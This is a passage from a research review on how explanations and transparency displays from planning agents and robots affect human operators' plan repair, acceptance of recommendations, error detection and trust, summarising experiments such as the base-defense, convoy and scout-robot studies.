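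Without a time limit, the high level led to fewer collisions, wrong movements and requests for clarification than the medium level, but it did not significantly speed up completion or increase trust. With a time limit, none of these differences was significant, although the researchers had expected the medium level to be best.

The experiment is weak evidence that people benefit from additional detail only when they have time for it. The researchers did not test whether the gap between the high and medium levels differed between the two groups. Their p-values are also corrected for three comparisons, and without that correction the values of .11 and .12 would both be about .04. Of the students with a time limit, 43 percent preferred the high level and 40 percent the medium one. Some found the detail calming, while others found that it slowed them down.

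The robot's instructions were always correct, so students did well if they followed them exactly. The researchers counted any movement that departed from the instructions as wrong. If the robot had misjudged an obstacle, the students with the most precise instructions might have been the most likely to hit it. They had no explanation of why the robot chose the route that they could have checked against the camera image.

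### Seeing what a set of goals will produce

People can also repair a plan before the robot carries it out. *Polaris*, a robot-programming system from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, lets people specify a series of goals, such as "the plate is in the cupboard". An automated planner then works out the actions. The Plan Visualizer, a separate view, shows these actions on a map, where users can go through them and see the situation that should follow each one.

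In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) tested the visualizer in a study of 32 people, 17 of whom had access to it. Participants had ten minutes to program a robot to bring them a dirty cup and plate, wait while they washed the dishes, and then put the dishes away. One possible mistake was forgetting to make the robot wait until the clean dishes were on the drying rack.

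The researchers calculated how many actions a person would have to perform during each plan for all the dishes to end up clean and in the cupboard. Plans made by people with the visualizer required less of this help (p = .017). The groups did not differ significantly on the other two measures of plan quality, which were how many of four objectives the robot achieved and how many it could have achieved. The difference in help would fall just short of significance after correcting for testing three measures. Eight of the 17 people with the visualizer produced a correct or nearly correct plan, as did 6 of the 15 without it.

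Two people relied heavily on the visualizer but could not fix their errors, and their plans could meet an average of 0.5 of the four objectives. Eight others appeared to use it to check and correct their work, and their plans averaged 3.6. Porfirio and colleagues considered plan quality when they sorted people into these groups, so the difference does not show that checking produced better plans. But the two unsuccessful users illustrate a limit of the visualizer, which shows an unwanted action but leaves the user to work out which goal or condition would prevent it. Three participants said in interviews that they found it difficult to think in goals rather than actions. People who edit the plans of language-model agents may similarly see a bad step without knowing which instruction to change.

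### Choosing which goals to give up

Sometimes a plan falls short because no plan could achieve everything the person wants. Planning researchers call this oversubscription. The repair is to give up some goals, and an explanation can help by showing which goals conflict. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), tested explanations based on minimal conflicts. A set of goals $G$ is a minimal conflict if no plan achieves all of it, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable:

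$$G \text{ is unsolvable, and } G \setminus \{g\} \text{ is solvable for every } g \in G.$$

Suppose a parent has time for any two of shopping, soccer training and a music lesson, but not all three. The current plan includes shopping and soccer. If the parent asks why it leaves out the music lesson, the software's explanation is that adding the lesson would mean dropping shopping or soccer. If the lesson is part of several conflicts, the parent must drop at least one other goal from each to fit it in. The explanation therefore covers how to make room for the lesson as well as why it was left out.

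The researchers recruited 100 online participants for each of three tasks: a parent's afternoon of errands, parcel delivery with limited fuel, and data collection by a Mars rover. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for high-scoring plans. Everyone could choose goals, have the software compute a plan and try again for up to 30 minutes. Half of them could also ask about conflicts, so the comparison measures what explanations add to trial and error. The table shows the p-values for the difference in average points between the two groups.

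| Task | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | .01 | .01 | .01 |
| Parcel delivery | 37 | .46 | .01 | .01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | .16 | .65 | .88 |

Explanations helped people find better combinations of goals throughout the parent's afternoon task and in the later part of the delivery task. In the rover task, people with explanations did better early on, but those without them caught up, and the difference was never clearly established. The rover task had the most conflicts and was probably the least familiar. People who had already used the software for another task did better on it, and the advantage of explanations looked larger among them but was still not significant.

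The results may somewhat overstate the benefit of explanations. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, about a quarter of first-time users. This exclusion could not apply to the group without the option to ask questions, so people with little interest in the task were more likely to remain in that group. Many participants returned for later tasks in the same group, which would have carried the imbalance over.

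*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report on the project by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, covers 40 people per task and reports the same clear benefit in the parent's afternoon task. People who asked more questions tended to earn more points in all three tasks, but the correlations were only about 0.3 and not significant. Three participants were unsure whether adding a goal ruled out just one of the goals listed in a conflict or all of them. Someone who wrongly thinks they must give up all of them will sacrifice more goals than necessary to add one.

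In the 2022 study, the researchers asked participants who received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16 percent mentioned conflicts between goals, which the other group had been told about. Another 14 percent wanted to know what the rules of the task allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. The conflict explanations do not cover these rules, although such a handover, if allowed, would give people another way to improve the plan.

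## Accepting or rejecting recommended plans in control simulations

Operators who supervise several unmanned vehicles seldom have time to rebuild a faulty plan. Researchers who study them usually give them a simpler way to correct one. An agent recommends plan A and shows an alternative, plan B, and the operator chooses between them. Plan A is usually better, but not always.

In a series of US Army experiments, participants defended a base with drones, ground vehicles and boats. Before each mission they received four messages, two of them relevant, about patrols, the state of the vehicles or the commander's wishes. They then read the objective and picked a plan. Plan B was better in three of the eight missions, because the agent had not taken such outside information into account.

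A correct acceptance means choosing A when A is better, and a correct rejection means choosing B when B is better. Someone who always chose A would be right in five of the eight missions but would never catch an error. Researchers therefore report both rates, and some also calculate sensitivity ($d'$), which rises only if people get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

### Three transparency levels

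Most of these researchers base their screen designs on a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model adapts a theory of situation awareness in which people perceive what is around them, then understand it, then predict what will happen next. Each of the model's transparency levels supports one of these steps.

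| Level | What the screen adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, current state and proposed plan | Plan A sends a drone, Hawk, and a ground vehicle, Panther, to search for a man. A map shows their routes. |
| 2 | The agent's reasons and the constraints it considered | Hawk is the fastest drone. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both search well in poor visibility. |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and uncertainty | Hawk should arrive first. The length of the search is uncertain, and the plan assumes that it will be short. |

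The example adapts wording that Bhaskara (2017) quotes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review of the early experiments. The levels are usually cumulative, so a level 3 screen includes everything from levels 1 and 2. Comparing the top and bottom levels therefore cannot separate the effect of reasons from the effect of forecasts.

Researchers also apply the levels differently. Some add expected outcomes and uncertainty together, some add them one after the other, and some add only uncertainty. Bhaskara notes that Chen's group did not consider all three levels essential. An operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

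### The base-defense experiments

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave every participant eight missions at each of three levels of detail. The lowest level showed only the basic plans. The middle level added reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as the effect of fog on speed, by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text.

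Participants accepted about 76 percent of the correct recommendations at the lowest level of detail, 87 percent with reasons, and 89 percent with reasons and uncertainty. Reasons account for nearly all of the improvement, and the last two figures do not differ significantly. A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reports that people also rejected more of the wrong recommendations when they had more detail. But each person saw only five correct and three wrong recommendations at each level, so the 11-point gain from reasons amounts to about one more correct acceptance for every two people.

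The additional detail did not slow people down or increase their workload, which Mercado and colleagues measured with a questionnaire and eye tracking. Trust rose, but only once the screen included uncertainty.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) ran a similar base-defense task. One version of the screen showed a map with the vehicles and proposed routes, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also showed the uncertainties in each plan. People performed better with the more detailed screens, and their trust matched the agent's accuracy more closely. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues consider the slower responses a small drawback given the better decisions. The two experiments found similar effects on accuracy and workload but different effects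 on speed.

### Checking a recommendation against the map

At the University of Western Australia, researchers developed a related task with many more missions, in consultation with the Australian defense department. People choose one of two vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others can detect them, and each of these counts for a stated percentage. Hazards on a vehicle's route can change its figures. In effect, the better vehicle is the one for which

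$$\sum_i w_i\, b_i > 50\%,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of factor $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the vehicle is better on that factor and 0 if it is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that time and detectability count for 45 percent each and fuel for 10 percent. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and uses less fuel. Vehicle 2 needs 28 minutes but is harder to detect. A storm then adds 14 minutes to vehicle 1's journey, so vehicle 2 is now better on both time and detectability, which together count for 90 percent. If the software, called the Recommender, doesn't account for the storm, it scores vehicle 1 as better on time and fuel, a total of 55 percent, and recommends the wrong vehicle.

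With the least detailed display, people have to notice the storm on the map and work out its effect themselves. The most detailed display includes bar charts of the Recommender's scores, with a symbol above each bar for every hazard counted in that score. The storm would appear on the map but not above vehicle 1's bar, so anyone who compared the two could find the error without doing the whole calculation.

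*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people on 120 missions each. Everyone saw the calculated scores, but only half saw how the automated Recommender had arrived at them. The Recommender was reliable on 65 percent of missions for some people and 90 percent for others.

| | Scores only | Scores and calculation |
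|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, 0–100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

These differences are about 0.7 standard deviations for correct acceptances, 0.8 for time and 0.3 for workload. Trust did not differ between the displays. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that icons and graphs made people faster, whereas earlier experimenters had mostly added text. This difference in format could also explain why people slowed down in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues.

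The calculation helped most when the Recommender was less reliable. Among people who saw only scores, those with the less reliable version correctly accepted recommendations much less often than those with the more reliable one (a difference of 1.06 standard deviations). Among people who saw the calculation, the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that detail makes people less likely to ignore good advice from an unreliable source. However, they counted an acceptance as correct only if the person also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Some of the gain may therefore come from people judging the information better rather than choosing better vehicles.

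Seeing the calculation did not make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations. When the Recommender was 90 percent reliable, people who saw the calculation rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations, even though their display contained the evidence against all of them. People who saw only scores rejected 67 percent. When the Recommender was less reliable, people who saw the calculation rejected 76 percent. They probably checked less carefully when they expected the software to be right. The figures for the more reliable version are rough, because each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

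### Fewer good plans rejected

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) counted an acceptance as correct whenever the person chose the right vehicle. They gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with the least detailed display and half with the most detailed one. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions. On average, the students made the following numbers of mistakes per 100 missions:

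| | Good plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail | 10.5 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| More detail | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Accepting every recommendation | 0 | 25 | 25 |

More detail prevented about four mistakes per 100 missions, nearly all of them rejections of good plans. People correctly rejected 72 percent of bad plans with less detail and 73 percent with more. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 because people accepted more good plans without accepting more bad ones. This is a real improvement, but a modest one if accepting a wrong plan is far worse than rejecting a good one.

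With more detail, students also decided faster, in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and rated their workload slightly lower. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

Before the main task, the students practiced on 20 missions without the Recommender and chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time, roughly as often as they later did with the Recommender and the less detailed display. The comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice, but it suggests that the recommendation alone made their choices faster without making them more accurate, and that accuracy improved only when they could see the basis for the recommendation.

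Tatasciore and colleagues also told 67 of the students how confident the Recommender was in each recommendation. The students knew that recommendations marked "highly confident" were right 90 percent of the time and those marked "somewhat confident" 60 percent of the time. The researchers hoped that the lower rating would prompt students to study the detailed display more carefully.

The confidence statements changed which mistakes students made, but they did not help students tell good plans from bad ones or improve overall accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students accepted 91 percent of good plans and rejected 64 percent of wrong ones when the Recommender was highly confident, compared with 87 percent and 74 percent when it was somewhat confident. Seeing more detail did not change this pattern.

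Students who saw no confidence statements rejected 73 percent of wrong plans. "Somewhat confident" therefore seems to have made students hardly any more vigilant, while "highly confident" made them less vigilant. The overall harm was small only because few of the wrong plans were rated "highly confident."

### Letting operators choose how much to see

If people skim detail that is always on the screen, they might read it more carefully when they have asked for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 50 missions with less detail, 50 with more, and 50 in which they could choose. The Recommender was right 80 percent of the time.

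Students asked for more detail on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. Of the 88 students in the second experiment, 21 never asked for more detail and 12 always did. In the first experiment, students asked for more detail on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest). They did not ask for it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

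Being able to choose the level of detail did not make students better at telling good recommendations from bad ones in either experiment. In the first, they accepted 88 percent of good plans with less detail, 92 percent with more and 91 percent when they could choose. Neither correct rejections nor sensitivity differed significantly. Students agreed with the Recommender more often when they had more detail or could ask for it.

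The first experiment may have been a poor test of detail, because students studied the map before each recommendation appeared, and missions with less and more detail came in random order. The second experiment removed the preview and grouped the missions by level of detail. In the first block of 50 missions, sensitivity did not differ between levels. In the third block, students with more detail had higher sensitivity than those with less, by 0.60 standard deviations (p = .03). This comparison involves only about 30 students per group, but it suggests that people need practice before they can use a complicated display well.

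Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones. On average, more detail increased correct acceptances, sensitivity and trust, sped up decisions and reduced workload. It did not increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The pooled analysis is better evidence than any single experiment, although all six used much the same task.

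Tatasciore and colleagues report, however, that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more detail led to fewer correct rejections and lower sensitivity. This experiment was apparently not part of the pooled analysis, since all four earlier experiments in that analysis showed higher sensitivity with more detail. More detail can therefore make people worse at judging recommendations, even in a similar task.

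### One more fact in the convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which adding a single fact was expected to do harm. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. They also answered messages from their commander and searched camera images for armed people. The commander's messages also confirmed whether there was any activity in the area, and sometimes showed that a suggestion was wrong.

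The first experiment had 60 participants, most of them students, in three groups. One group read only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. Another also read the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third read the reason and when it was reported, such as one hour ago. Everyone received 18 recommendations, six of which were wrong.

The researchers expected the reason to help, but they expected the age of the report to undo some of the benefit by making people complacent. They measured complacency mainly by how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

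| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct suggestions rejected, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.80 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.80 |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds (p = .001) without slowing decisions, but adding the age of the report reversed most of this gain (p = .016). The groups did not differ significantly in how many correct suggestions they rejected. Nor did they differ significantly in total correct decisions (p = .145), so the evidence of a benefit is limited to wrong acceptances. In the Australian experiments, by contrast, detail mainly stopped people from rejecting good plans.

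Reasons probably helped people catch errors by showing them which fact to check. If RoboLeader gave fog as the reason and the commander had just reported that the area was clear, the conflict was obvious. Without a reason, people had to work out which of the many messages mattered.

The harm from adding the report's age is harder to explain as overload, since the addition was only a few characters long. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age was ambiguous. People could not tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate, and they may have deferred to RoboLeader when in doubt. Explaining clearly what the age meant might have prevented this. The experiment is therefore better evidence against adding facts that people cannot interpret than against long explanations.

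In the first experiment, people had information about hazards on their current route but not on the suggested one. In the second, they had information about both, and the reason had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. Wright's (2016) dissertation on both experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that people with more background information rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whatever message they saw.

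In the second experiment, showing people the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, as they performed worse and decided faster. But Wright also found signs that background information offset some of the harm. Among people who read only the reason, the amount of background information did not affect complacency. A reason and a fuller map may partly substitute for each other, since both give people something to check a suggestion against.

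### How consistent the results are

The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published up to January 2021. In six of them, people responded to an agent's proposals. More detail generally helped people evaluate the proposals correctly, and none of the six found a change in workload. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another.

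The benefits of more detail were less certain in other tasks. People who supervised an agent and could take over from it tended to do somewhat better with more detail, but nuclear operators who had to use separate displays to watch an agent run a whole plant did not. The evidence was unclear for people who only watched an agent.

van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which more detail made decisions less accurate. But their six proposal experiments do not include the convoy studies, and they searched only for peer-reviewed articles and conference papers, which excluded technical reports. They also could not combine the results statistically, because some articles reported very little about their data. Their conclusions rest largely on which experiments found an effect and which did not. This makes it hard to allow for the size of each experiment, and the samples ranged from 10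 to 176 people. In Bhaskara's earlier review, which does include the convoy studies, the highest level of detail did not always produce the best results.

The most consistent finding across these studies is that people do better when a recommendation comes with reasons. The benefit of more detailed reasons varies more. In the first base-defense experiment, showing uncertainty barely increased correct acceptances. In the convoy experiment, showing the age of a report harmed performance, but showing the Recommender's calculation helped people accept good plans.

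Results on correct rejections also conflict. People correctly rejected more recommendations when given reasons in the convoy experiment and more detail in the first base-defense experiment, but not in the pooled Australian data. Differences in the source of the errors may explain these conflicting results. In the American tasks, a wrong recommendation conflicted with information the operator had received separately, so operators could learn from a reason what the agent had missed. In the Australian task, people had to compare symbols and numbers in several parts of the screen. The detailed display also labeled one vehicle "better" on each factor and outlined its bar in green, which made the Recommender's conclusion easy to copy. Researchers could test this explanation by using both kinds of error in one task.

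### Why detail helps more in these tasks

These results are more favorable to detail than those from most of the prediction and error-finding experiments, and much of the difference comes from the design of the tasks. People had only two plans to choose from, so they could correct the decision just by rejecting the worse one, whereas the supervisor at the depot would have to work out a new plan.

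People also knew the task well. Training for the convoy experiment took about an hour and a half, and the researchers sent home anyone who then scored below 90 percent on the tests. In the Australian experiments, people watched training presentations and completed 20 practice missions by hand, so they knew how to find the right answer before they saw a recommendation. They then judged at least 120 missions and learned after each one whether they and the Recommender had been right. In other experiments where people saw a new kind of explanation only a few times, they had much less chance to learn which parts of it to read.

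Most importantly, the evidence needed to catch each error was on the screen or in the messages. The map showed the storm that the Recommender missed, and the commander's message contradicted RoboLeader. By contrast, the person judging temporal-logic rules had to imagine a losing route that the page didn't show. If the storm were missing from both the map and the Recommender's calculation, the detailed display would look consistent and might make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

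Errors were also far more common than they would be with software approved for real missions. The agents gave wrong advice on up to three missions in eight, and the Australian researchers told people in advance that the Recommender could be wrong. Even so, people with the detailed display caught fewer errors when the Recommender was 90 percent reliable than when it was 65 percent reliable. If it were wrong once in a thousand missions, operators would have even less reason to compare the bars with the map each time.

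## Trust and decision quality measured in the same experiment

In the pooled Australian experiments, more detail raised people's trust in the Recommender but did not help them reject more of its wrong recommendations. To find out how often explanations raise trust without helping people catch errors, researchers must record trust ratings and decisions from the same people and know which recommendations were wrong. A series of experiments with a simulated scout robot meets both requirements.

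### A scout with a broken camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an experiment that recruited 160 online workers. Each person searched a foreign town with one robot in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building with a sensor for chemical and similar weapons, a camera that could spot gunmen and a microphone. It then declared the building safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

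Some people worked with a robot that was always right. Others had a robot with a broken camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it reported some dangerous buildings as safe. About one in six of its reports was wrong. People discovered the errors when they went into each building and learned what was inside.

The robot gave one of three kinds of message. Some people heard only the verdict, such as "I think the place is safe". Others also heard a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment". A third group heard the verdict and what each of the three sensors had detected.

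### From probabilities to sentences

The robot generates these messages from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The robot cannot observe directly whether a building is safe. Its model contains the probability of each sensor reading in a safe building and in a dangerous one, and after a scan it calculates

$$b(\text{safe}) = \frac{P(\text{safe})\,P(\text{readings}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{safe})\,P(\text{readings}\mid\text{safe}) + P(\text{danger})\,P(\text{readings}\mid\text{danger})}.$$

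Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all buildings contain gunmen. In the model, the camera shows nobody in 90 percent of safe buildings and 10 percent of dangerous ones. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 20 percent of safe buildings and 80 percent of dangerous ones, and friendly talk in the rest. If the camera shows nobody and the talk is friendly, the probability that the building is safe is $0.36/(0.36+0.01)$, or 97 percent. If the talk is suspicious instead, the probability is $0.09/(0.09+0.04)$, or 69 percent.

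The robot then compares the risk to its teammate with the time the gear would add, and chooses the verdict with the higher expected reward. It may still declare the building safe with 69 percent confidence. Software fills sentence templates with the chosen action as the verdict, the calculated probability as the confidence figure, and a description of the sensor readings.

When the camera breaks, it shows nobody even if gunmen are present, but the microphone still works. The two readings then conflict, and the robot's confidence is lower for verdicts that are likely to be wrong. People could therefore catch errors by distrusting verdicts with low confidence figures, or by noticing that the camera and microphone readings conflicted.

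### More errors caught, and more trust

The table shows the average results.

| Robot | Message | Trust in its ability, 1–7 | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Verdict only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | With confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | With readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Reliable | Verdict only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
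| Reliable | With confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Reliable | With readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both the confidence figure and the sensor readings significantly improved decisions, mission completion and trust. Their effects did not differ significantly, and neither made a significant difference with the reliable robot. Each group had only about 18 to 31 people, so moderate differences could have gone undetected.

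Wang and colleagues did not report how many of the robot's errors people caught, but the table allows an estimate. Let $A$ be the share of correct decisions, $C$ the share of verdicts followed and $e$ the share of verdicts that were wrong. People who follow a right verdict add equally to $A$ and $C$. Following a wrong verdict adds only to $C$, and rejecting one adds only to $A$. The share of wrong verdicts that people rejected is therefore

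$$d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - C}{2e}.$$

If one verdict in six was wrong, people who heard only the verdict rejected about 43 percent of the faulty robot's errors. Those who also heard a confidence figure rejected about 72 percent, and those who heard the readings rejected about 67 percent. People with explanations also followed more of the robot's correct verdicts, about 96 percent with the confidence figure and 91 percent with the readings, compared with 78 percent with the verdict alone. Sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from these averages, rises from about 0.6 with the verdict alone to 2.3 with the confidence figure and 1.8 with the readings. Repeated searches may have changed the share of wrong verdicts that people encountered, but the estimates are similar if that share was one in five.

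Trust and error detection therefore rose together in this experiment. The share of the robot's verdicts that participants followed did not differ significantly between messages, so that measure alone would not have shown this. Someone who rejects the robot's four errors in 24 buildings follows 83 percent of its advice, as does someone who rejects four correct verdicts.

The confidence figure helped far more here than the confidence statements did in the Australian experiment. There, even recommendations with the lower confidence rating were usually right, so a low rating was a poor reason to reject one. Wang and colleagues did not publish the robot's confidence figures for right and wrong verdicts, but people's decisions suggest that its confidence was clearly lower when it was wrong.

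### Similar ratings for good and bad robots

People who heard only verdicts rated the faulty robot about two points lower than the reliable one. The gap was half a point among people who heard the readings and almost zero among those who heard confidence figures (6.15 and 6.18). The ratings from the confidence groups alone could not have shown which robot was faulty.

The equal ability ratings are compatible with better detection because people can judge a robot's ability by how useful it is. A robot with a broken camera is still useful if it warns people when to doubt it. People who heard the faulty robot's confidence figures made at least as many correct decisions as those who heard the reliable robot's, so the equal ratings fairly reflected what each team achieved.

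*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) supports this reading with a reanalysis of the 105 people who had the faulty robot, including some who heard a further type of explanation. In the second and third missions, trust was highest among people who rejected a wrong verdict and then followed the next correct one. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with the share of correct decisions (0.54) than with the share of verdicts followed (0.28). These correlations combine people who heard different messages, so they partly reflect differences between the messages.

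Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, allowed for those differences and found that people who made better decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, although everyone in the same group received the same advice. Each additional correct decision out of 24 was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. A second experiment with 159 people gave a similar result. However, the evidence that people's success affected their ratings of the robot's ability was weak, and only 78 people in the 2016 data answered all the questions about ability. People may have been giving the robot credit for their own choices, or good decisions may have made them feel better about everything in the task.

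Gurney and colleagues list 13 ability questions, two of which ask directly about the camera. Someone who gave those two the lowest rating and the rest the highest would average 6.08. The groups that heard explanations from the faulty robot averaged 6.15 and 6.07, so if Wang and colleagues averaged all 13 answers, few people in these groups can have rated the camera as broken. People in these groups had learned when to put on the gear, but apparently not what was wrong with the robot.

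*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) distinguishes local trust, which concerns particular functions or situations, from global trust in the whole system. People could have well-calibrated local trust in each verdict and still give a global rating that was too high for the robot's own accuracy, and an average over 13 questions cannot show this. Sanneman and Shah recommend combining trust scales with a measure of behavior, such as how often people follow the robot.

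### Feeling informed without finding the fault

People who heard the faulty robot's confidence figures rated their understanding of how it made decisions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.66 for people who heard only verdicts. This concerned Wang and colleagues, because a figure such as 78 percent contains no information about the sensors or how the robot uses them. They warned that people could use the figure to make good decisions and still be unable to diagnose or repair the robot. They did not test this, because they only asked people whether they understood.

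*Is It My Looks?*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, describes a later experiment that included such a test. Sixty-one students at an American military college each completed eight missions of 15 buildings with what they believed were eight different robots. Half of the robots gave confidence figures. In every mission, the robot got three of its 15 verdicts wrong, and afterwards the students had to name the parts that needed repair.

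| | Verdict only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability, 1–7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Rated understanding, 1–7 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Verdicts followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Named the faulty parts correctly | 41% | 28% |

The confidence figures again improved decisions. By the same calculation as before, students rejected almost none of the wrong verdicts without the figures and about two-thirds with them. But students given the figures also felt that they understood the robot better, yet were worse at finding its fault (p = .001). The researchers suggest that these students relied on the number without thinking much about its source, whereas those who heard only verdicts had to work out from experience what was wrong.

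A confidence figure can therefore help people detect wrong verdicts while making them worse at diagnosing the fault. The figure may be enough for a scout who only has to survive the mission, but a supervisor deciding whether the robot can go out again needs to know that the camera is broken. The robot's software could also generate a sentence about how often its camera misses gunmen, which would draw attention to the camera, but neither experiment tested this.

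Wang and colleagues also point out that students followed 78.9 percent of the verdicts from robots that gave figures, close to the 80 percent that were right. This match alone doesn't show calibrated trust, because someone who followed 78.9 percent of the verdicts at random would decide correctly only about 67 percent of the time. The students did better because the verdicts they rejected were mostly wrong.

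### Two sensor readings or three

The closest test of level of detail in this series is in a companion paper. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, compared messages that gave two sensor readings with messages that gave three. The shorter set included the weapons sensor and the camera but left out the microphone. The results for people with the faulty robot were:

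| | Verdict only | Two readings | Three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, 1–7 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 |
| Rated understanding, 1–7 | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% |

The third reading significantly improved all four measures, while two readings were not significantly better than none on any of them. In an earlier analysis, limited to the people who heard two readings or only a verdict, two readings did make people feel they understood the robot better, but did not clearly improve their decisions.

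The microphone mattered because its reading could contradict the broken camera's. If gunmen were in a café, the message with two readings truthfully reported that the robot had detected no dangerous chemicals and seen no gunmen. Both readings were consistent with the robot's wrong verdict that the café was safe, so even someone who suspected the camera could not tell whether the verdict was right. The third reading would have told them that the robot had also overheard a suspicious conversation.

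Wang and colleagues tested two readings and bare verdicts first, with 30 people assigned to each robot, and added three readings and confidence figures in a second wave, with 25 assigned to each. This weakens the comparison, because people in the two waves may have differed in other ways. The same problem affects the comparison of confidence figures with bare verdicts in the table of main results. In the experiment with military students, however, each person worked with both kinds of robot, and the confidence figures still improved decisions.

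The researchers also changed the wording between the waves. If the robot judged a building dangerous, the message with two readings also said that the person should not enter without protective gear and that the gear would slow them down a little. The researchers left this out of the message with three readings as redundant. That message was therefore not necessarily longer, so the result is better evidence for adding the decisive fact than for adding more text. Unlike the age of the report in the convoy experiment, the microphone reading was clearly relevant to the decision.

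The two 2016 papers share most of their participants. For people with the faulty robot, the averages for bare verdicts, confidence figures and three readings match in both papers, apart from rounding. The companion paper's 202 participants therefore consist of the roughly 140 in the first paper and about 60 who heard two readings. The papers are one body of evidence, and the reanalyses by Wang and by Gurney use the same participants.

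Dropouts may also have affected the results. The researchers excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. Judging by the group sizes, nearly all were in the second wave, which would have lost almost a fifth of its participants. If the people who struggled most were the most likely to leave, the results for confidence figures and three readings look somewhat better than they should.

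### A reason given in advance

An explanation can also tell people beforehand why a machine might make mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested such an explanation with students who judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

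The reason helped students who had a reliable aid, because it stopped them from giving up on good advice after a few mistakes, but it encouraged students who had an unreliable aid to follow bad advice. Wang and colleagues argue that such an explanation works more or less as an excuse, since it was not meant to help people decide which individual answers to doubt. Their scout robot, by contrast, gave a confidence figure and readings that could change with every building.

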